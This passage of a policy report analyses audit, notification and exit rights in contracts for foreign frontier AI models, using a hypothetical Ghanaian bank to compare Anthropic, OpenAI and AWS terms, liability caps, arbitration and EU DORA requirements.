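# Audit, notification and exit rights in contracts for foreign frontier AI models

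## What the three rights are and how to tell whether they are enforceable

Audit, notification and exit rights are terms in a contract between an organisation and its supplier. An audit right lets the customer inspect the supplier, a notification right obliges the supplier to report incidents and changes, and an exit right lets the customer leave with its data and enough time to move. Bank supervisors in many countries require such terms when a bank outsources part of its work. Banks, ministries, hospitals and firms now also rely on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The company that develops the model and sells access to it, called the provider, is usually in another country.

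Few countries have a provider of their own. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that two countries control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems, and that the cost of keeping up with the leaders at least doubles every year and may rise as much as 3.5-fold. It calls the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries, to varying degrees, "dependent states". More than 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026), but only a handful have backed theirs with dedicated spending on computing.

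An organisation in a dependent state cannot vote on the provider's regulation and seldom has a domestic regulator with power over the provider, but it does have a contract. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), which draws on evidence from four African countries, advises organisations to seek audit rights, notice of model updates and security incidents, and support when the contract ends. The paper also notes that a contract can divide tasks, information, liability and remedies between the parties, but cannot change the role that a statute assigns to them.

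### A bank in Ghana

A hypothetical mid-sized bank in Accra uses an American model to draft credit assessments for small firms. The rules and contracts it faces are real. A loan officer gives the model an applicant's accounts and payment history, the model drafts a few pages on the firm's ability to repay, and the officer corrects the draft and decides whether to lend. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses a provider's model in its own work.

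A Ghanaian bank has reasons to want this. In August 2026 the central bank urged lenders to use digital transaction data to extend credit to small firms (Commey, 2026, *BoG urges banks to tackle Ghana's $4.8bn SME financing gap*). In PwC's *Ghana Banking Survey 2026* (2026), bankers complained of high default rates, slow debt recovery and poor information about borrowers. Citi Newsroom (2026) reported that AI models in Ghana already analyse customers' transactions to assess credit, while regulation is still evolving.

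The split of work between the model and the officer follows from the Bank of Ghana's Outsourcing Directive (2024). A bank may outsource the processing of loan applications with the central bank's prior written approval, but it may not outsource the decision whether to grant credit. The directive also repeats a ban on storing customer information on public cloud services. The bank in the example therefore removes names and account numbers from the data it sends, but it would still have to satisfy the central bank that the remaining data no longer counts as customer information.

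If the model's behaviour changes, it may start to rate traders with irregular incomes lower, in drafts that read as fluently as before. If the model becomes unavailable, a backlog of applications builds up.

### Three ways of buying

The bank can buy access to the model directly from the provider, through a cloud company, or as part of another vendor's software. The cloud company is sometimes the seller and sometimes only hosts the model and collects payment.

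| Way of buying | The bank's own contracts | Contracts between others | Who runs the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | With the provider | Provider and its suppliers | The provider |
| Through a cloud company, provider as seller | With the cloud company and with the provider | Provider and cloud company | Either, depending on the product |
| Through a cloud company, cloud company as seller | With the cloud company | Cloud company and developer, or an open licence | Usually the cloud company |
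| Inside another vendor's software | With the vendor | Vendor and a cloud company, a provider or both | Whichever company the vendor chose |

In a direct purchase, the company that owes the duty also has the means to perform it. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers in the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the United Kingdom contract with an Irish subsidiary. All other customers contract with the American parent, Anthropic, PBC, as the bank in Accra would.

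Buying through a cloud company splits that duty. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out many developers' models through its Bedrock service, and *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* identifies the seller of each. Anthropic sells its own Claude models there, so the bank accepts Anthropic's terms on top of its agreement with AWS. The bank pays AWS, which hosts the model, and Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* disclaim Anthropic's responsibility for the platform. The licence from Twelve Labs, another developer on Bedrock, states that AWS is not a party to it and bears no liability under it. An auditor who wanted to examine both the model and the machines it runs on would need rights against two companies. AWS itself sells the Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba developed, and the bank's main contract for those is with AWS. Microsoft likewise licenses some models under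 its own customer agreement. For the Grok models, it gives their developer, xAI, the right to enforce its usage policy against the customer, although xAI and the customer have not signed a contract with each other.

When a cloud company sells access to a model, the model's developer may still be the one operating it. According to Microsoft, when a customer buys Claude through its Foundry service, Anthropic runs the model, processes the data and is responsible for meeting the promised service level. AWS offers a second product, Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates with the data outside AWS's boundary, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Platform on AWS with managed AI agent tools*. Under AWS's terms for that product, as reproduced by the tracking site ConductAtlas, the customer acknowledges that Anthropic will process the customer's content "in a location of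 their choosing".

The bank can take the third way without noticing, by buying loan-management software that includes a drafting function. The software company Hyland passes the terms of AWS and of the model developers down to its own customers in its *Additional AI Terms* (2026). Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* records three software contracts that bind the customer to the "most current version" of Anthropic's terms. The bank thus takes on duties under a document that Anthropic can revise, while its requests for an inspection or for help go to the vendor, which can pass on only the rights it holds. The Bank of Ghana does not count software acquired on licence or subscription as outsourcing, but it does count cloud computing services. A model inside subscription software is arguably both, and on one reading the directive's contract requirements would not apply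 to it.

### What each right would give the bank

An **audit right** entitles the deployer, its auditor or its regulator to inspect the provider's records, systems or premises. It would let the bank check who can read its applicants' data and which version of the model drafted a disputed assessment.

A **notification right** requires the provider to tell the deployer, within a stated time, about incidents, model changes, new subcontractors, government orders or withdrawal of service. It would let the bank test a changed model on old loan applications before loan officers rely on it for new ones.

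An **exit right** entitles the deployer to end the agreement, take its data, and receive help and continued service while it moves away. It would let the bank keep processing applications while it adapts its system to another model.

The time limit in a notification right matters because the customer often has a deadline of its own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring the provider to report a breach early enough for the customer to meet its regulatory deadline, which is 72 hours under both the EU's and India's data protection rules. The Bank of Ghana tells banks to report breaches of customer confidentiality "immediately" but sets no time limit in hours for the supplier, so a bank that wants one has to negotiate it.

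### The clauses that decide what a right is worth

Five ordinary clauses determine what happens when a provider refuses to honour one of these rights. The examples come from Anthropic's standard terms as they would apply to a customer in Ghana.

The *governing law* is the law that a judge or arbitrator uses to interpret the contract, here that of California. The *forum* is the place and the body that hear the dispute. *Arbitration* replaces the court with a private decision-maker whose ruling binds both sides and can be enforced by a court. The bank would first spend up to 45 days trying to settle informally, then argue its case in English before a single arbitrator in San Francisco. Both parties can still seek equitable relief, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it. This is the relevant remedy for an audit right, because money would not give the bank access to a server room.

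A *liability cap* limits the damages the losing party pays. The cap equals the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except for certain claims by third parties, such as copyright holders. The terms also exclude lost profits and the cost of buying a substitute. A bank that had paid $40,000 in that period could recover at most $40,000, however many loans it had failed to make. *Force majeure* excuses a party whose failure results from circumstances beyond its reasonable control, such as floods or wars. A government order that forbids the service would probably qualify, though an arbitrator would consider whether the provider could have avoided or narrowed it.

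### The enforceability test

A right can fail long before anyone reaches an arbitrator, or after the arbitrator has ruled. Readers can find where a right fails by asking five questions.

1. **Is it written down?** The words must be in the contract that binds the provider, and precise enough for someone to show a breach.
2. **Can it be used?** The deployer needs money, skilled people and physical or technical access, and there must be something that an inspector can meaningfully examine.
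3. **Will anyone order it?** A court, an arbitrator or a regulator must have power over the provider and be willing to use it.
4. **May the provider lawfully comply?** No contract overrides an order from the state in which the provider operates.
5. **Does the remedy arrive in time to matter?** An order to restore a service is worth little to a bank that has already lost its borrowers.

A right that fails any one of the five gives the deployer little control. The solution depends on which one it fails, because a better lawyer can fix a failure on the first but not on the fourth.

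Suppose the same bank keeps its servers in a data centre across town. The Bank of Ghana treats data centres as a core function, so the bank must submit the draft contract for approval before signing. The contract must let the bank audit the operator and its subcontractors, and must give the central bank "direct, timely and unrestricted access" to the operator's systems, with on-site inspection where necessary. The bank can use this written right in practice, because an auditor can drive over in a morning, test the generators, read the visitors' log and find the bank's own racks. If the contract is under Ghanaian law, a court in Accra can order the operator to let the auditor in, and the central bank can refuse to approve a renewal. A Ghanaian operator can lawfully comply, since the building is under the authority of the same state whose central bank wants the inspection.

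The bank could rely on these rights for most purposes. They are weakest on timing, because a lawsuit might take a long time, judging by what bankers told PwC about recovering debts. However, the contract must provide for a transition period in which the operator keeps the service running, and the bank's staff can reach their own machines.

### What is different about a model

A provider can change a hosted model overnight for every customer without any of them installing anything. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects a system's behaviour without a public disclosure that ties it to a named version and date. The change may be to the model itself or to what surrounds it, such as the standing instructions the provider adds to each request, the safety filters, or the routing that determines which model answers.

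Abraham and Bucknall scored nine providers on their public documentation. All nine offered versioned names for their models, but only five documented a way to keep using one fixed version, and only two published a central list of which version each general name currently referred to. DeepSeek, a Chinese provider, has kept the name "deepseek-chat" in service since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. No provider published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated for safety. The study covers only public documentation, so a negotiated contract might promise more, but the bank would still have trouble checking that the provider had kept the promise. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* advises customers to renew their due diligence whenever the model version changes, but customers can do this only if they know that it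 has changed.

Secrecy also makes inspection harder. Providers of closed models guard their weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, as trade secrets. Abraham and Bucknall could not examine the weights, standing instructions or routing at these providers. Even with access to the weights, an auditor would learn little about why a trader in Kumasi received a poor assessment, because billions of numbers cannot be read like a ledger. It would be more useful to compare the provider's record of which model served the bank with its record of which model it had tested. The bank can also test the model from outside, but six of the nine providers had clauses that restrict benchmarking or competing uses in ways that may discourage independent evaluation.

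Audit rights are also harder to use when the machines are abroad and shared. An auditor in Accra can inspect racks that belong to the bank, but a provider's data centre abroad serves many customers from the same machines, and the provider can reasonably refuse an inspection because it would expose other customers' data. Microsoft lets Claude customers choose between "Global" and "US" zones, but neither guarantees a server in Ghana. The Bank of Ghana asks a bank that uses a foreign supplier for evidence that the supplier will respect its powers of access and inspection. This evidence helps with the first question of the test but does little for the third, because the central bank has no direct authority over a company in San Francisco.

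The last difference is that a foreign state can order the model withheld, as the United States did in June 2026 when an export order led Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access is a privilege the producing state grants and can revoke within days. The bank hardly needed to ask the fourth question about a data centre across town, but the answer for the model depends on a government with which the bank has no contract and no standing.

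### Small markets and low incomes

A jurisdiction is small for bargaining purposes if a provider could lose all its customers there without changing its plans. It is lower-income if its banks, ministries and regulators cannot readily pay for foreign lawyers, specialist auditors and a backup provider. Ghana has both disadvantages, Iceland has only the first, and India, a very large market with low average incomes, has mainly the second.

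Under Anthropic's standard terms, a bank in Reykjavik gets Irish law and an arbitrator in Dublin because Iceland belongs to the EEA. A bank in Tokyo gets California law and a San Francisco venue, as does a bank in Accra. Membership of a large legal bloc probably explains this difference, since neither national income nor the size of the national market alone can.

The same clause is then more useful to some deployers than to others. The bank in Tokyo can hire Californian counsel and treat the expense as routine. The bank in Accra could recover $40,000 at most, and would probably spend more than that on the arbitration. Market size therefore mainly affects whether a provider will put a right in the contract and whether it needs to care about a regulator's displeasure, while income affects whether the deployer can use the right and how long it can survive while waiting for a remedy. Several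 small countries might overcome the disadvantage of market size by negotiating together, but someone would still have to pay for the audits.

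## What the providers' published contracts grant

Anthropic and OpenAI each spread their standard contract over several linked documents. The main agreement covers payment, suspension, liability and disputes. A data processing addendum, a supplementary contract on the handling of personal data, takes effect with it, and further pages set usage rules and prices. An organisation has to read these documents together to find its audit, notification and exit rights. For instance, neither main agreement gives a right to inspect the provider, but the data addenda give a narrow one.

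The Anthropic clauses discussed here were in force in late November 2026. OpenAI introduced its Services Agreement on 31 May 2025, according to *New OpenAI Services Agreement* (2025), and ConductAtlas dates the current version to 1 January 2026. The two versions appear to differ little. The current clauses that ConductAtlas (2026) quotes on reduced functionality, refunds and indirect damages match the May 2025 text, and its machine-written summary describes the same liability cap, compulsory arbitration and similar grounds for suspension. The clause on audit reports also appears unchanged in OpenAI's edition for US federal buyers, which the General Services Administration approved in April 2026. However, ConductAtlas (2026) also logged that OpenAI modified five sentences on 13 June 2026. It shows which ones only to paying subscribers, so other customers would have to compare copies they had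 saved.

### Ending and suspending the service

Under Anthropic's Commercial Terms, either side may end the contract without giving a reason. The customer can do so immediately on giving notice, but Anthropic must give 30 days' notice. Anthropic may also end the contract immediately if it reasonably believes that the law forbids it to serve the customer. Access stops when the contract ends, and the terms provide no transition period. If Anthropic gave 30 days' notice, the bank in Accra would have that long to find another model, test it on old loan applications and obtain the central bank's written approval for the new supplier.

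OpenAI's agreement runs for a fixed term set out in an order form. Apart from a few special cases, such as a copyright claim against the service, either side can end it early only if the other becomes insolvent, closes down, or commits a material breach and fails to fix it within 30 days. This protects the customer if OpenAI no longer wants to serve the customer's market, but it also holds the customer to any minimum spending it has promised.

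A provider can also suspend the service, which has the same immediate effect on the bank as termination but leaves the contract in place. Anthropic may do so if it reasonably believes that its services are at risk, the customer has broken the usage rules, the law forbids the service, or serving the customer would materially increase its costs. It may also suspend the service if one of its own suppliers cuts it off. The cost ground matters to small markets. If the Bank of Ghana demanded expensive on-site inspections, Anthropic could arguably suspend service to the customer bank instead of paying for them.

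Anthropic promises "reasonable efforts" to give written notice of a suspension and to restore access. The sentence does not require advance notice, and on one reading Anthropic could wait to give notice until the cause of the suspension is over. The next sentence excludes all liability for the consequences of a suspension.

OpenAI's grounds for suspension are narrower. Under the May 2025 text, it may suspend the service if the law requires it, if the customer breaks the agreement, or if the customer's use creates a "Security Emergency", which includes a risk of legal liability for OpenAI. The list does not include rising costs or a supplier's withdrawal. OpenAI promises reasonable efforts to notify the customer beforehand, though it may act first where necessary, and to keep a suspension for security reasons as narrow as possible. The suspension clause does not exclude liability, but the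 force majeure clause excuses failures caused by government action, except failures to pay. A customer would therefore apparently still owe any fixed fee while a government order kept the service offline.

### Changes to the terms and to the model

Anthropic can change its terms by posting a new version, which takes effect after 30 days, or immediately if a change in the law prompted it. Anthropic offers to email customers when it posts one. OpenAI gives at least 30 days' notice of a change that, in its sole judgement, materially affects the customer. OpenAI's other changes take effect when posted.

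If a customer signs an order form with OpenAI rather than buying through the website, revisions that OpenAI announces later do not apply to that order form unless the law requires them. OpenAI's agreement lets other customers who dislike a revision stop using the service or terminate under the termination clause, but that clause covers only breach and insolvency. A customer with a minimum commitment could stop using the service and still have to pay for it.

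A change to the model poses a greater risk to the bank in Accra than a change to the contract. Anthropic's Commercial Terms do not require the company to announce that a model will change or retire. OpenAI's agreement requires the company to email the customer if an update "materially reduces" the service's functionality, but does not specify how far in advance. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, and must give 30 days' notice if it does. An update that made the model give lower ratings to traders with irregular incomes would probably not trigger this clause, because the model would still perform the same functions.

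Leaving under this clause can also be expensive. When the agreement ends, any unpaid part of the minimum commitment falls due immediately, unless the customer terminated "for cause". It is unclear whether a reduction in functionality counts as cause. If the bank had committed to $200,000 for the year and left after paying $50,000, OpenAI could claim the other $150,000. The edition for US federal buyers omits this requirement and adds a pro rata refund if OpenAI discontinues a service the customer has bought, so OpenAI can evidently accept terms that are more favourable to the customer.

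Providers announce model retirements through deprecation policies, which they publish alongside their technical documentation. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, a model's page on Bedrock shows, where applicable, the earliest date the model can retire and a notice period, which is six months for most models and 45 days for the rest. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, has no such guaranteed date. It follows OpenAI's own deprecation terms, which include a notice period but make exceptions for safety and compliance. A bank could therefore lose the model early in cases where it would have the least warning from other sources.

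It is uncertain whether a customer could enforce a provider's deprecation policy. OpenAI warrants that its services will materially conform to its published documentation, so a customer could argue that retiring a model before the published date breaks that warranty. An Anthropic customer would have a weaker argument, because Anthropic disclaims all warranties that its terms do not expressly state, and those terms do not list a deprecation policy among the documents that form part of the contract.

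### What the data addenda add

Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) gives every commercial customer an audit right. On request, Anthropic first supplies assurance reports from auditors it hires, such as a SOC 2 report on security controls. The customer may also send its own auditor, normally once in twelve months and at its own expense. The customer and Anthropic must agree on the start date, scope and duration beforehand. The customer must also pay Anthropic's reasonable costs, unless data protection law requires the audit or a security breach prompted it.

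These conditions fit badly with banking supervision. A data protection authority can require a second audit within the year, but the exception does not mention a central bank. If the Bank of Ghana ordered a second inspection under its outsourcing rules, the customer bank would therefore have to wait until the addendum allowed another audit, and would probably pay both sides' costs. The addendum gives the central bank no right of entry of its own, although the customer bank could presumably name it as its auditor if the central bank signed a confidentiality agreement.

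The audit's scope is the larger obstacle. It covers the controls relevant to the addendum, such as who can read customer data and how Anthropic encrypts it, but does not expressly cover which version of a model served the bank or how Anthropic tested it. An auditor might be able to examine these indirectly, because Anthropic also undertakes to test, approve and monitor changes to technology that processes customer data, and a model arguably fits that description. But the audit cannot begin until both sides agree on its scope, and Anthropic could object that the addendum concerns data protection.

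OpenAI (2025) allows an audit only "to the extent required by Data Protection Laws". The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies that process data on a customer's behalf to submit to audits. A Ghanaian bank would first have to show that a law covering OpenAI's processing gives the bank the same right. Even then, OpenAI may offer a summary of its assurance reports instead if the law permits. The customer pays for any inspection, may hold only one a year, and must treat the findings as OpenAI's confidential information. The main agreement entitles the customer to a copy of the latest assurance reports once a year, whatever data protection law provides.

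The addenda contain the firmest notification rights in either contract. Anthropic must report a breach of its security that affects personal data within 48 hours of becoming aware of it. A customer with a 72-hour reporting deadline would have at least 24 hours left, even if its regulator counted from when Anthropic became aware. OpenAI promises notice "without undue delay" but sets no specific deadline.

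The bank in Accra could lose this protection by stripping out names and account numbers to satisfy the central bank. If the data were then no longer personal data, neither provider's duty to notify would cover a leak. A small trader's accounts may well remain identifiable without a name, so the duty might survive, but the bank would be telling its supplier that the data is personal and its regulator that it is not.

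Both providers must also announce new subprocessors, the companies they hire to process a customer's personal data. An Anthropic customer has 15 days to object on reasonable privacy or security grounds, and if it does, the two sides look for a solution in good faith. An OpenAI customer has 30 days to object, but OpenAI may announce the change in a blog post, so a customer that wants an email has to subscribe. If OpenAI and the customer cannot agree, either may terminate the affected services, so objecting can also give OpenAI a right to end them. In either case, OpenAI refunds the unused prepaid fees.

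When the contract ends, a customer has 30 days to ask Anthropic for a copy of all its data, and OpenAI returns or deletes personal data as the customer instructs. Neither company promises to help the customer move to another model.

### Buying the same model through AWS

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a more generous discontinuation rule than either provider. The AWS Customer Agreement (2026) requires it to give at least 12 months' notice before withdrawing a material function of a generally available service that the customer is using. There are exceptions for emergencies, intellectual property disputes and compliance with the law.

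The 12 months' notice probably protects Bedrock itself, not Claude or the other outside models that customers rent through it. The AWS terms that ConductAtlas quotes class other companies' models on Bedrock as "Third-Party Content", and the notice periods of six months or 45 days would make little sense if every model already carried 12 months. AWS may also end the whole agreement on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. It may end it immediately if a partner whose technology it uses withdraws, or to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", which need not be orders.

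The right to retrieve data has a similar gap. AWS normally lets a former customer retrieve its content for 30 days, but not if AWS ended the agreement for cause, because a partner left, or at a government's request. A bank that used AWS both to run the model and to store its loan files would need a copy of those files elsewhere.

Anthropic's promises cover less when AWS runs the model. The terms that AWS publishes for Claude on Bedrock contain the same suspension clause and liability cap as Anthropic's direct terms, so either company can interrupt the service. They also incorporate Anthropic's data addendum, but Anthropic has no access to the customer's data on Bedrock, so the addendum's audit right applies to a company that does not hold the data. The promise to report breaches within 48 hours applies to failures of Anthropic's own security, so the bank would depend on AWS to report a leak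 from AWS's machines.

It is unclear whether the addendum applies to Claude on Bedrock. According to Anthropic's *How do I view and sign your Data Processing Addendum (DPA)?*, the use of Claude on a third-party platform is governed by that platform's terms. This is hard to reconcile with the Bedrock contract, which makes Anthropic the seller and includes its addendum. A bank should get a written answer from both Anthropic and Amazon before it signs.

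The table compares the standard terms. Its AWS column covers only the Customer Agreement and the notice periods for models on Bedrock.

| Right | Anthropic | OpenAI | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Audit:** assurance reports | On request | Once a year | Not in the main agreement |
| **Audit:** inspection | Data controls only, normally once a year, at the customer's expense | Only where data protection law requires it, once a year, at the customer's expense | Not in the main agreement |
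| **Notification:** personal data breach | Within 48 hours | "Without undue delay" | Not in the main agreement |
| **Notification:** changed or retired model | No duty in the main terms | Notice of materially reduced functionality, with no set period | Usually six months or 45 days before retirement |
| **Notification:** suspension | Reasonable efforts, not necessarily in advance | Reasonable efforts, in advance where possible | On suspension |
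| **Exit:** when the provider may end the contract | 30 days' notice, or at once if the law forbids service | Mainly for uncured breach or insolvency | 30 days' notice, or at once for several reasons |
| **Exit:** data | Copy on request within 30 days | Return or deletion of personal data on instruction | 30 days to retrieve it, with exceptions |
| **Exit:** continued service during a move | None | None | None |

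### Liability and disputes

Anthropic caps its liability at twelve months' fees, even if its own negligence caused the loss. For products still in beta testing, the cap is $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is lower.

OpenAI uses the same twelve-month measure but removes the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. It also drops its exclusion of indirect losses, such as lost profits, if it breaches confidentiality or fails to maintain promised security measures, though those losses still count towards the cap. OpenAI's current *Service terms* (2026) prevail over the main agreement where the two conflict, and leave customers of its financial products responsible for decisions they make using those products.

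The two companies also handle disputes differently. Anthropic divides both the governing law and the place of arbitration between Ireland and California, depending on where the customer is. OpenAI divides the governing law in the same way, but the arbitration clause in its May 2025 text does not vary by region. After 60 days of informal talks, any customer may bring its claim before National Arbitration and Mediation, an American body. Hearings can be held by telephone, by video, on paper, or in person in San Francisco or another agreed place. The customer pays the filing fees if it starts the case. A bank in Accra may well find a video hearing more convenient than Anthropic's arrangement, but a bank in Dublin would lose the Irish place of arbitration that Anthropic's terms provide.

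Anthropic's terms give a customer more freedom to seek a court order, because they let either side seek equitable relief. OpenAI's exception to arbitration for court orders covers only misuse of the service and infringement of intellectual property, so a bank that wanted OpenAI to admit its auditor would have to ask the arbitrator.

### Two banks without the service for 19 days

Suppose the bank in Accra and a bank in Dublin each buy directly from Anthropic on the standard terms, spend $200,000 a year, and lose the service for 19 days. A real Irish bank would probably also have an addendum under the EU's rules for financial firms, which could improve its position.

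If each bank pays a fixed annual fee, the share that corresponds to the lost days is:

$200,000 × 19 ÷ 365 = $10,411, or about $10,400.

The banks paid this amount for service they did not receive. The contract does not require Anthropic to return it, because the terms contain no general right to a refund.

A usage-based customer has even less to claim. It pays for the text it sends and receives, so it runs up no charges while the service is down. A bank that normally spends $200,000 a year this way would spend about $10,400 less and have no fee to reclaim. If it had bought credits in advance, it could use them once the service returned. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) make such credits non-refundable, except where the law requires otherwise, and unused credits normally expire after a year, so a customer could lose money if its credits expired during the outage.

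Suppose each bank also pays $60,000 for a replacement model and another supplier's staff to install it, and loses $90,000 in income from loans it could not process in time. Adding the $10,400 fixed fee for the lost days brings each bank's total loss to $160,400. The table shows how much of this each bank could hope to recover, with OpenAI's May 2025 terms for comparison.

| Loss | Amount | Anthropic, suspension on a permitted ground | Anthropic, suspension in breach of contract | OpenAI, suspension in breach of contract |
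|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for the lost days | $10,400 | Nothing | Possibly all | Possibly all |
| Replacement | $60,000 | Nothing | Nothing | Possibly all |
| Lost income | $90,000 | Nothing | Nothing | Probably nothing |

If Anthropic suspended the service on a permitted ground, the no-liability clause would bar the entire claim. The suspension would fall outside the clause if the bank could show that Anthropic's belief that it had such a ground was unreasonable, for example because no law forbade the service. The bank would still have to prove a breach of contract, even though Anthropic provides the service "as available" and does not warrant that it will be uninterrupted. The contract also excludes liability for lost profits and substitute services. OpenAI's contract does not expressly exclude the cost of a substitute, so an arbitrator might award the $60,000.

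The losses in this example are below the $200,000 cap, so the cap has no effect. It would matter more to a new customer that had paid little.

Buying through AWS would not fill the gap. AWS excludes liability when its services are unavailable, except for any credits it owes for missing a promised service level. It gives no credits for periods when it has suspended the customer, and the customer must still pay any charges that arise during the suspension.

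The Ghanaian bank would have to bring its claim in San Francisco under Californian law, and the Irish bank in Dublin under Irish law. If they wanted a court order instead, they would apply to courts in California and Ireland respectively. The liability limits apply only as far as the law permits, so identical wording could leave the two banks with different claims.

Neither arbitration could restore the service in time. Even if a bank complained on the first day, the outage would end 26 days before Anthropic's 45 days of informal talks ran out, and 41 days before the end of the 60 days under OpenAI's rule. The Irish bank would save the cost of travelling and hiring Californian lawyers, but if its own lawyers charged $500 an hour, they would use up the $10,400 in less than 21 hours.

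## What European bank regulators require in the contract

The bank in Dublin could not lawfully use Claude on Anthropic's standard terms alone. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms' contracts with technology suppliers to include certain provisions, and the standard terms omit some of them. For instance, the standard terms do not require Anthropic to cooperate with the bank's supervisor.

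### How a rule for banks reaches their suppliers

Under DORA's contract rules (EUR-Lex), if a bank buys from a supplier that refuses the required terms, only the bank breaks the law. Insurers, payment companies, fund managers and crowdfunding platforms need the same terms, so a supplier that refuses them risks losing much of the financial sector. It is usually simpler for the supplier to offer everyone the same addendum.

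DORA's common requirements help small customers. A small bank in Malta would have little chance of negotiating an inspection clause with a Californian company on its own. Under DORA, it needs the same clause as the largest bank in Frankfurt, so the supplier may well have drafted it already.

The rules cover information and communication technology (ICT) services, a broad category. According to Osborne Clarke's *DORA Regulation FAQ* (2025), the providers covered include cloud companies, data centres, and even banks and insurers that provide such services to other financial firms. *Frontier AI and DORA*, by Goodwin, a law firm that advises suppliers, treats frontier models as ICT services.

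Before signing, the bank must investigate the supplier, check for conflicts of interest and consider whether it could easily find a replacement. It must also keep a register of all its ICT contracts. If a planned contract would support a critical or important function, the bank must tell its supervisor in good time.

### Terms for every contract and terms for critical functions

Article 30 of DORA lists basic terms for every ICT contract and adds stricter terms for contracts that support a critical or important function. Roughly, a function is critical or important if its failure would materially harm the firm's finances, services or compliance with its licence.

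| Subject | Every contract | Added for critical or important functions |
|---|---|---|
| **Audit** | The supplier cooperates fully with the bank's supervisor | The bank, its appointee and its supervisor may inspect the supplier without restriction |
| **Notification** | The supplier announces in advance any change in where it provides the service or processes data | The supplier reports developments that might materially affect its ability to meet agreed service levels |
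| **Incidents** | The supplier helps the bank, free or at a price set beforehand | The supplier tests its contingency plans and takes part in the bank's simulated cyberattacks |
| **Service levels** | A description | Precise quantitative and qualitative targets |
| **Exit** | Termination rights with minimum notice periods, and return of data in an accessible format, even after insolvency | A transition period during which the supplier keeps the service running |

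The bank decides which functions are critical, and its supervisor can challenge the decision. If loan officers in Dublin could write their own assessments during an outage, with some delay, the bank could reasonably class the drafting as non-critical. DORA would then not require a right to inspect Anthropic or a transition period. That classification would be harder to defend if the bank had since cut the staff who used to write the assessments. If a function becomes critical during the contract, the bank must inform its supervisor and obtain the stricter terms.

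For critical functions, DORA requires a much wider inspection right than the providers' data addenda give. The contract must grant "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", and no other agreement or policy may impede their use. The yearly, pre-agreed audit in Anthropic's data addendum would therefore not be enough.

If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, however, DORA lets the parties agree on "alternative assurance levels", which allows the use of assurance reports such as SOC 2. The bank must base the frequency and subject of its audits on risk. For technically complex services, it must also check that its auditors have the right skills, which may be difficult for a frontier model. DORA does not specify who pays for an audit, so a provider could still charge the bank for its time.

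The notification term may not cover changes in an AI model's behaviour. A supplier has to report a development only if it might affect the agreed service levels, which for online software usually measure availability and speed. A new model version could meet those targets and still rate loan applicants differently. The bank can close this gap by including the model's behaviour in the service levels, for example by requiring its ratings on 500 old loan applications to stay within an agreed margin.

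Article 30 does not require compensation either. A contract could comply with DORA and still contain Anthropic's liability cap and its exclusion of lost profits. In the earlier example of a 19-day loss of service, the Dublin bank would be entitled to help with the incident but could still bear most of its $160,400 loss.

### Leaving the supplier

Article 28 requires every ICT contract to let the bank terminate in four situations:

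- The supplier has significantly breached the law or the contract.
- The bank's monitoring has revealed circumstances that could alter the supplier's performance, including material changes to the arrangement or to the supplier's situation.
- The supplier has shown weaknesses in how it manages ICT risk, particularly in protecting data.
- The contract prevents the supervisor from supervising the bank effectively.

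Anthropic's customers can already end their contracts at any time without giving a reason, which covers all four termination grounds in Article 28. OpenAI's standard agreement gives customers narrower termination rights, so a bank would need to add the missing grounds. The bank would also need to negotiate what happens to its minimum spending commitment, because Article 28 lets it end the contract but doesn't cancel what it owes.

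A harmful model update would probably fall under the second ground, but the bank would have to notice the change first, because the wording refers to circumstances that the bank identifies through monitoring.

For critical functions, the bank must also have an exit strategy. It must identify alternatives, write a plan for moving the service and data, and test that plan. It must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or giving its clients a worse service. The strategy must also cover the supplier ending the contract, since the Dutch financial markets authority (AFM) includes premature termination among the risks.

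The transition period in Article 30 must suit the complexity of the service, but DORA sets no minimum length. Anthropic gives thirty days' notice when it ends a contract, which might be enough for a simple summarising tool but would probably be too short for a lending system that the bank must retest with another model.

Article 30 also does not mention suspension by the supplier. A suspension leaves the contract in place, so a provider could argue that the transition period has not begun. A careful bank would have the addendum require the provider to keep the service running in that case too. That requirement still could not oblige an American company to break an American export order.

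### When the model provider stands behind another supplier

A contract for a critical function must state whether the supplier may subcontract the service "or material parts thereof", and on what conditions. The EU's subcontracting standard, Commission Delegated Regulation 2025/532, specifies those conditions. The supplier must announce material changes to its subcontracting early enough for the bank to assess them. The bank can object, and can terminate the contract if the supplier makes the changes anyway. The standard also extends the bank's and the supervisor's inspection rights to the subcontractor.

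Whether a bank has the right to inspect a model provider depends on who sells and runs the model. When AWS sells and hosts a Qwen model, Alibaba has supplied the model but provides no continuing service. Alibaba is therefore probably a licensor rather than a subcontractor, in which case the bank would have no right to inspect it.

For Claude on Bedrock, where Anthropic is the seller, the bank would need Article 30 terms from both Anthropic and AWS, because an addendum from AWS alone would not change Anthropic's commitments.

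The standard fits best when a vendor builds a provider's model into its own software, as Cogny does with its marketing analytics service. Cogny's *DORA Addendum* names Anthropic as the subcontractor that runs the language model, under Anthropic's Commercial Terms. Those terms contain no inspection right for Cogny to pass on, so a bank that used the product for a critical function would first need Cogny to obtain better terms from Anthropic. Cogny states that its service makes no decisions that directly affect a customer's regulated activity, so the problem may not arise for many customers.

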